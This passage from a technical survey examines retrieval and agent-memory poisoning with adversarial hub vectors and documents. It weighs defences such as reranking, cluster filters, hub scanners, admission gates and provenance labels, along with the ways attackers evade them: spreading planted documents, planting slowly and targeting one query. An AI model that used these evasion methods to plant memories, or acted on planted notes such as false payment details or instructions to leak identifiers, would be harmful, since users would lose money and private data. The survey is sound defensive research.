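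The lost recall may come partly from differences between query and document embeddings. When a system subtracts the average document embedding from a query embedding, those differences make up a larger share of what remains. Documents whose embeddings happen to point in the same direction as those differences then rank higher than before.

noHub spreads positions evenly so that they have no centre, but it evidently preserved few of the original neighbours. Its low occupancy on two collections is of little value because the search also stopped returning the right documents.

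### Reranking by a second model

A reranker rescores the candidates from the first search, usually by processing the query and each text together. The new score doesn't depend on an item's position among the embeddings, so a hub ranks high only if its text scores well with the query.

A reranker can only rank the candidates it receives, which may be one reason it did not stop the Black-Hole Attack on LongRAG. The attacker in that test could also attach relevant-looking text to a planted vector. Chen and colleagues' topic documents were about the questions, which helps explain why reranking reduced their effect by only a few points.

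A single universal hub made from text should be the easiest case for a reranker, because it takes up only one candidate place and its wording has to cover many subjects at once. But none of the studies described here tested one on such a hub, and a general instruction, such as whom to copy into every message, might still look relevant to most requests.

### Filters that group the retrieved texts

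Planted items often resemble one another, and some defences use this similarity to identify them after the search. TrustRAG divides the top ten results into two groups and treats the denser group as malicious. When Li and colleagues tested it against their attack, it flagged 73.7% of the planted vectors placed at document centroids and 58.3% of those placed among public queries.

These rates are too low when planted items fill most of the places. On HotpotQA, vectors at document centroids filled about 7.7 of the ten places. Removing 73.7% of them leaves two planted items and at most 2.3 genuine ones, so almost half of the items passed to the model are still planted. Vectors placed among public queries filled 9.3 places, and by the same calculation, about four planted items and less than one genuine item remain. The filter also has to run on every query, because the planted items stay in the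 store.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, deal with the shortage of genuine texts by retrieving more candidates first. Their filter has four steps:

1. It retrieves ten texts instead of five.
2. It removes near-duplicates, defined as texts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.
3. It groups the remaining texts, with a distance threshold that it sets separately for each query.
4. It scores every group of three or more texts and removes the one with the highest score. Groups score higher if they are larger, more compact and closer to the query.

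The main tests used attacks that planted five texts for one known question. With the language model Llama-2-13B, the filter reduced the share of questions that received the attacker's answer from 77–87% to 2–8%, and raised the share answered correctly from 23–30% to 80–88%. The researchers then let an attacker use feedback from the filter to choose five less similar texts. This attack succeeded for 23% of questions, compared with 77% without the filter.

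The filter never removes a group of fewer than three texts, so a single adversarial hub would pass through. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weak when a search returns only a few planted items. It might do better against the near-identical Black-Hole vectors, but it computes new embeddings from the texts with its own model, so an attacker could avoid the check for duplicates by giving each vector a different text.

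An agent's memory also contains many genuine texts that resemble one another. Ruth's store might hold four memories of chasing late payments. A request about a late payment should retrieve all of them, but they would resemble a coordinated attack. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, the filter removed 35.6% of the genuine texts retrieved. Accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% without the paraphrases.

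### Limits on how often a memory appears

A system could also limit exposure directly, for example by showing any one memory in at most three of every ten result lists. This would cut the planted note in Ruth's store from nine appearances to three, wherever its embedding lies. It would also cut the memory of her name and business from six to three. A topic hub that appears only for her three invoice requests would stay within the limit.

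An attacker could get around such a cap by planting several versions of the same note and letting each appear a few times. To prevent this, the system would have to count similar memories together, which would again penalise genuine ones. A cap also doesn't prevent the first few appearances, and one may be enough to cause harm if the agent then sends an invoice to the wrong person.

The closest tested method is LEDGER, from *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026). Behnam designed it for another purpose, to work out how much each memory contributes to an agent's success. This is impossible if the same memories always appear together. For each request, LEDGER takes the 20 most similar memories, then gives about 40% of the places to the ones it has retrieved least often and the rest to the most similar.

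Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on HotpotQA, rose by 2.7 on LoCoMo and did not clearly change on LongMemEval. The loss came from questions for which the ordinary search had already found all the evidence, where accuracy fell by 6.9 points. Varying the results in this way therefore keeps accuracy acceptable, at least in collections where the ordinary search often misses evidence.

Behnam's experiments had no attacker, and the rule would probably do little to stop one. With five places, a hub that ranks among the three most similar memories would still appear every time. A newly planted memory would even get first priority for the reserved places, because the system has never retrieved it.

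## Defences that find or refuse hubs

A defender can look for hubs by running a set of probe queries and counting how often each item appears in the results. Some defences check items already in the store, and others check each new item before storing it. The defender can then delete a suspicious item or hold it for review, whereas the score corrections and result filters in the previous section leave it in the store.

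### How a scanner scores each item

The Adversarial Hubness Detector, which Habler and colleagues built at Cisco, is an open-source scanner for vector databases. In their tests it ran 10,000 probe queries per scan and retrieved the top 20 items for each. Half of the probes were randomly chosen stored items and half were cluster centroids, though the scanner can also use real queries. Every appearance adds to an item's hub rate h, with more weight for high ranks and close matches. The scanner then converts the rate into a robust z-score, which up to a constant factor is

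z = (h − median rate) / MAD.

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the items' rates and the median rate.

An ordinary z-score uses the mean and the standard deviation, and a strong hub inflates both. In a store of n items, no ordinary z-score can exceed √(n − 1). In Ruth's store of 20 memories the limit is about 4.4, so no memory could reach the threshold of 5 above which Habler and colleagues treat an item as a potential threat. A few items with extreme rates barely change the median and the MAD.

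The robust version is undefined if more than half of the items have the same rate, because the MAD is then zero. This would happen in Ruth's store if 15 of her 20 memories each appeared once in her ten requests. Pathak and Sharma, who use a similar score for single topics, avoid the problem by setting a minimum for the divisor.

The scanner adds further signals to the count, with smaller weights. One measures how widely an item's appearances spread over different kinds of query. It groups the probe queries into C clusters, takes the share p of the item's appearances that comes from each cluster, and calculates

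spread = −Σ p ln p / ln C.

The score is 1 if a document's appearances are divided evenly among the clusters and 0 if they all come from one. In the tests, universal hubs scored 0.92 and topic hubs scored 0.06. The scanner also looks for near-duplicates and checks stability by adding random noise to the probe queries and recounting.

It is unclear how the stability check helps. The score rises when an item appears about as often under noise as without it, which a central item should do. But Habler and colleagues credit the check with catching "brittle" hubs, which are made by averaging document embeddings and whose counts changed by up to 68% under noise. The score would make those hubs look less suspicious because they are unstable.

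### What the scanner found

Habler and colleagues measured recall, the share of planted hubs found, at different alert budgets. An alert budget is the share of the store that someone reviews, starting from the highest score.

| Collection | Items | Planted hubs | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (images) | 5,010 | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 9 |
| Food-101 (images) | 5,010 | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 |
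| MS-COCO (images) | 5,008 | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 9 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 5,008 | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 |
| FiQA (financial text) | 5,005 | 5 | 5 (0.1%) | 5 |

On Food-101, the count alone found eight of the ten hubs in the first ten alerts. Adding the spread score raised this to all ten, but the full set of signals found only nine.

These hubs were easy for the scanner to find because the researchers optimised their vectors directly, without having to produce an image or a text, and did nothing to hide them. Habler and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the scanner for future work.

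They also scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted items to estimate the number of false alarms. A 0.1% budget would send 1,000 harmless passages to a reviewer. A fixed cutoff would do better, because all these passages scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the smaller collections scored 13 to 17. That comparison mixes collections of very different sizes, but a separate test by Pathak and Sharma supports the method at a larger scale. The scanner found all their planted hubs among 100,000 documents within a 0.4% budget.

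Detection becomes harder as the share of planted items grows. The next table gives the probability that a planted item scores higher than a genuine one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Planted share | Average of five collections | MS-COCO | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
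| 30% | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Planted items compete with one another for places in the result lists. Even if they fill every list, each appears on average 50 times as often as an average item when they make up 2% of the collection, but only 10 times as often at 10% and 3.3 times at 30%. Habler and colleagues consider shares above 10% unlikely and easy to notice by other means. This is reasonable for a large collection, but in a memory of 50 entries, five planted ones make up 10%.

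### Refusing a hub at entry

A scanner leaves a new hub active until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma instead count at the moment of writing, in what they call an admission gate. For each probe query qⱼ, the system keeps τⱼ, the similarity of the item now in k-th place. The score of a new document d is the share of the M probe queries whose top k it would enter:

h(d) = (1/M) Σⱼ [1 if cos(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ, otherwise 0]

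If the score reaches a threshold θ, the gate holds the document for review. Pathak and Sharma chose θ so that the gate would hold 1% of a separate sample of 5,000 ordinary documents. With 100,000 documents, k = 10 and 5,571 probe queries, θ was 0.07% of the probe queries, or about four. An average document would be retrieved for about half a query.

The gate stopped every universal hub whose vector the researchers had optimised directly. It also stopped every topic hub at the main setting, where a hub reached 59% of its topic's queries on average, but only 58% of topic hubs with the E5 embedding model. Over five runs, it caught an average of 91% of the hubs made of text, ranging from 79% to 100%.

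A text that passed the gate was retrieved for fewer than about four of the 5,571 probe queries. The 9% of attacks that the gate missed were therefore weak hubs, and less alarming than they may seem, unless they targeted a kind of query that the probes didn't cover.

False alarms depended on the type of document. The gate stopped 1.1% of definitions and overviews, 1.2% of random documents and no passages from Simple English Wikipedia, but it stopped 86% of natural hubs, which Pathak and Sharma defined as the 1% of documents that queries retrieved most often. The natural hubs it stopped therefore make up about 0.86% of the collection, which accounts for most of the false alarms among random documents. In a second collection, of general web text, the gate stopped 94% of natural hubs.

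The paper concludes that someone has to check where the stopped documents came from, but its results suggest that the threshold also matters. Ninety-nine percent of the natural hubs reached at most 0.29% of the probe queries, while the topic hubs at the main setting reached 6.6% on average. A threshold of 0.3% would admit nearly all natural hubs and should still stop most adversarial hubs of that strength. It would let through more of the adversarial hubs that reach few queries, some of which the lower threshold already misses.

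The gate adds little delay. Scoring a document and updating the thresholds took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add it, while computing the embedding took 26.4. The gate's processing time does not grow with the store, because it keeps a short list of the closest items to each probe query and a new document changes only the lists it enters. Using an HNSW index instead of an exact search to get the thresholds changed 1.2% of the gate's decisions, none of them about an attack.

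### Whether to check each topic separately

A topic hub might stand out among the queries on its topic but not among all queries. The two teams disagree about whether a defender should therefore check each topic separately.

Habler and colleagues added ten topic hubs to a collection, along with 15 harmless items that were hubs for queries of every kind. Limited to ten alerts, an ordinary scan found none of the topic hubs, but a scan that used only queries on the right topic found all ten. Pathak and Sharma tested two gates on two collections and five embedding models, one that scored across all queries and one that scored each topic separately. In the main comparisons, scoring by topic caught nothing extra, and its average recall against text attacks was lower, at 0.85 compared with 0.91.

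Much of the disagreement comes from how each team decides what to flag. In the ordinary scan, the 15 harmless hubs used up all ten alerts. The topic hubs still scored high, and a randomly chosen one outscored a randomly chosen harmless item 99.5% of the time. A budget of a few dozen alerts would probably have caught most of them. A fixed threshold has no such limit, since it flags every item that exceeds it.

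Pathak and Sharma's threshold is also low enough to catch a hub that stays within its topic. About 5,070 of their probes were real queries across 328 topics, or roughly 15 per topic. A hub that reached 59% of the queries in its topic would appear in the results for about nine, more than twice the threshold. In practice, the hub also reached many queries outside its topic, because the embeddings all point partly in the same direction.

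The exception is an isolated topic with few probe queries. TREC-COVID, a set of coronavirus research papers, supplied a third of the documents in the main collection but only 50 of the 10,200 queries. A hub there could be effective and still pass both gates. The separate score did worse than the general one here because ordinary documents in such a narrow field are also concentrated. Adding probe queries on the topic would probably help more than giving it a separate threshold.

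### When the probes resemble documents

Counting also fails if the probes differ from what users ask. Li and colleagues tested a simple filter against their Black-Hole Attack:

1. Divide the store into clusters and take 0.1% of the vectors in each, or at least one, as probes.
2. Retrieve the nearest items to each probe and count how often each stored vector appears.
3. Take the median count among the vectors that appear at least once.
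4. Remove every vector whose count is more than twice that median.

The filter was tested on vectors planted at the centroids of stored documents and on vectors planted among public queries. The table shows how much of the top ten these vectors occupied before and after filtering.

| Collection | Planted at document centroids | Planted among public queries |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.97% → 7.09% | 93.36% → 91.90% |
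| MS MARCO | 54.87% → 1.50% | 38.99% → 17.37% |
| Natural Questions | 52.91% → 1.63% | 81.45% → 68.13% |

The filter preserved about 95% of ordinary search results, so it would be a good defence if every attacker used document centroids. It does little against vectors planted among queries because its probes are stored documents, and searches that start from them rarely reach the region where queries lie.

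Real queries, or public questions like those the attacker uses, would be better probes. The admission gate relies mostly on real queries, so it may not share this weakness, but neither team tested it against this attack. The Cisco scanner is more exposed in the configuration described above, where all its probes were stored items or their centroids.

A related defence, *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), checks positions instead of counts and filters a whole collection before any search. It divides the collection into clusters and flags documents very close to a centroid, where planted texts tend to gather. A language model also extracts each document's entities, purpose and relations and compares them with those of a few verified documents. The filter removes a document only if both checks flag it, which protects genuine texts that happen to be central.

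Li and colleagues tested this filter on HotpotQA, though they describe only the cluster check. With 10,000 clusters, it flagged 98.3% of the vectors planted at document centroids but only 13.5% of those planted among public queries. If they ran the cluster check alone, the complete filter could not remove a larger share, because it removes a vector only if the language model also flags it. The language model might not flag a planted vector whose attached text looks harmless.

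### Does evading detection weaken the attack?

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Misattribution Gap* that hiding a hub always makes it less useful, as a defender might hope. Their system is closer to agent memory than the large collections above. Three agents prepare business reports and share a store of 90 ordinary documents, and each query retrieves three of them. The attacker uploads one document, written like a company policy, that leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers they should leave out.

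To affect all three agents, the document has to appear for three different kinds of query. Its coverage score is the average cosine distance between queries over every pair of query types, counting a pair as 0 unless both queries retrieve the document. Planted documents scored between 1.48 and 1.54, and the eight ordinary documents tested scored 0. The formula as printed cannot produce 1.54, because the average cosine distance between three queries is at most 1.5. A missing factor of two would explain the discrepancy and would not affect the separation between planted and ordinary documents.

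According to a theorem in the paper, narrowing a planted document until it falls below the detection threshold cannot make the attack more successful and will normally make it less so. The supporting experiment used 25 modified versions of five planted documents. In 11 of them, coverage fell below the threshold and the attack stopped working. No version both evaded detection and kept its effect.

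This is suggestive evidence from a small test. The threshold was just below the lowest score among the planted documents in the same data, so a document that reached only two of the three query types would pass. Several planted documents in the wider study reached only two. These did less harm, but they still typically changed the output of one agent.

For a single hub, the underlying logic is close to arithmetic. If a defender removes every item that reaches at least a share θ of queries, any item that remains reaches less than θ. The conclusion depends on three premises, each of which can fail:

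- The probes represent what users ask. Vectors planted among public queries got past Li and colleagues' filter because its probes did not.
- The harm depends on breadth. A false bank account for Ruth's paper supplier needs to appear only once.
- The attacker plants one item, or a few. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that several narrow documents, each aimed at a different agent, could evade their check and together do the same damage.

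Even so, a threshold forces a universal attack to use more documents. A document that passes Pathak and Sharma's gate is retrieved by at most about three probe queries. To cover all 5,571 queries, an attacker would need at least 1,857 such documents, almost 2% of the collection, and each query would then retrieve only one of them.

### Many quiet documents around one query

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, later attacked their own gate by targeting a single query. They planted ten documents close to it, in slightly different directions. Each document reached few other queries, so the gate admitted nearly all of them, and together they took all ten places in the target query's results. In an HNSW index of 100,000 documents, the planted documents held 9.9 of the ten places on average.

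The attack also works with readable text. Each planted document repeated the words of the query and added a false answer. The language model Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer for 88% of the targets, and for none of them without the planted documents.

The next defence tested was a search for suspicious groups of new documents. A check for near-duplicates caught every tightly packed group, but the attacker could avoid it by spreading the documents out. A second check looked for new documents that reach the same probe queries. With both checks in place, the best attack still held 4.5 of the ten places, and 7.8 on the general web collection.

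They argue that no check at entry can solve this problem, and give a bound for any test that sees only the new documents and the probe queries:

share of attacks flagged − share of harmless uploads flagged ≤ TV(attacks, harmless uploads)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of upload have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. The bound is a standard result, so the argument depends on whether the distance is close to 0.

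To estimate it, they trained a classifier on thousands of groups of documents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 4.2% of attacks when the harmless uploads were artificial. The researchers had made these by taking groups of genuine documents on one topic and moving their embeddings to the kind of position that the attack uses. The classifier perfectly separated attacks from groups left in their natural positions, including those on niche topics. The result shows that position is the only clue available at entry, and that it is useless if real users upload material in the same places. The experiment does not establish how often they do.

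A detector that monitored search results did better. It flagged results dominated by recently added documents that hardly any other query retrieved, and it caught all the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Genuine new documents usually appear in the results of several different queries. Pathak and Sharma note that an attacker could plant the documents slowly, choose a popular query or send fake queries to imitate real interest.

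This attack is a counterexample to the broad claim that hiding weakens any poisoning, but not to the narrower claim about hubs. The ten documents control only one query, and the attacker must know roughly what it will be. Steering Ruth's assistant this way during unrelated tasks would require a separate set of documents for each kind of request.

### Counting in an agent's memory

As with score corrections, the user's real past requests would make the best probes for an agent's memory. They avoid the mismatch that made Li and colleagues' filter fail, and they make it harder for an outside attacker to check in advance whether a planted item will stay below a threshold. However, a new user has only a few past requests, which is also a problem for score corrections.

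Even 20 requests are enough to notice a strong hub. In a store of 50 memories with k = 5, an average memory appears in 10% of result lists, or two of 20, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. A hub that appears for half of all requests would appear about ten times. But a memory of Ruth's name and business might appear twelve times, and a useful memory about invoices could appear six times, so the count would flag legitimate memories as well as the hub.

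Thresholds set on large collections do not work for small memory stores. In a store of 50 memories where the average memory is retrieved for 10% of queries, a limit of 0.07% would block every useful memory. One memory is 2% of that store, so the alert budget cannot be smaller than 2%, and 50 examples are too few to set a 1% false-alarm rate. Habler and colleagues report perfect detection when up to 2% of items are planted, but that result may not hold here. Their hubs could be retrieved far more often than average, whereas a memory in this store can be retrieved at most ten times as often as average.

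The detector based on fresh, rarely retrieved documents would also work poorly, because new memories are fresh by definition and normally only one request would have retrieved a given memory so far.

Because there are so few memories, Ruth could also read the five most frequently retrieved in a minute, and all 50 in a few minutes. If the assistant asks her about a suspicious memory instead of deleting it, a false alarm need not do any harm.

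An agent's memory is also small enough to search by experiment after the agent has done something wrong. Ahad and colleagues remove one entry at a time, starting with the most frequently retrieved, and rerun the task three times after each removal. The first removal that stops the harm identifies the cause. The method found the planted entry in 21 of 24 usable attacks and flagged no entry in 14 harmless cases. It can separate a harmful hub from a useful one, which counting retrievals cannot do, but someone has to notice the harm first. It could also fail if two planted entries each cause the harm on their own, because removing either one would not stop it.

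### Recording where a memory came from

A source record, also called provenance, supplies information that an embedding does not contain. By count alone, the planted note in Ruth's store may look the same as a useful note about her business, but a source record would show that the useful note came from Ruth and the planted one from a stranger's email. Pathak and Sharma recommend using sources this way to judge the natural hubs that their gate stops, though they did not build the combined system.

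Filtering by source alone is imprecise. A system that refuses everything from unknown sources can keep false alarms down to 1% only if it already trusts 99% of harmless sources. That would be hard for an assistant that has to read emails from new customers.

Ahad and colleagues use the record of a memory's origin to limit what it can do. Their system labels uploaded documents as external and keeps the label in the database. Before an agent reads the text, the system removes phrases that tell the agent to include certain fields. An earlier method that stored labels only for the current session lost them in 101 of 110 cases, and in all of those the attack succeeded in the next session. The system with lasting labels blocked the attack in 107 of the 110.

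In a second, less favourable test, the system blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports, but on health records the result depended on the language model. Two models resisted 13 of 15 attacks, and two others resisted only 1 of 16. The labels survived in every case. The surrounding medical vocabulary seems to have led the two weaker models to include the identifiers, even after the system had removed the instruction to do so.

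Labels can also disappear when an agent rewrites its memories. If the agent summarises an external document and stores the summary as its own work, any claim the attacker put in the document is now labelled as trusted. A system could give each summary the label of its least trusted source, but much of an email assistant's memory would then count as external. When an agent acts on a planted note, its memories of doing so are also labelled as its own, since they record something it really did.

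A source record is also of limited use if nobody can tell which memory led to an action. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, distinguishes agents that request a memory through a logged tool call from systems that insert memories automatically. A monitor that reads only the tool calls has no record of automatic insertions, although developers can log them separately.

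Even a complete log is not enough to identify an attack. Leong's detector looked for a memory retrieval followed by an outgoing message. This sequence occurred in all 289 successful attacks in the tests where the agent had to fetch the planted content with a tool, but also in 25% to 58% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of the alarms would come from attacks. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

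Finally, a source record can be accurate even when the memory is false. If someone takes over the email account of Ruth's paper supplier and sends false payment details, the system will correctly record that the details came from the supplier's account.
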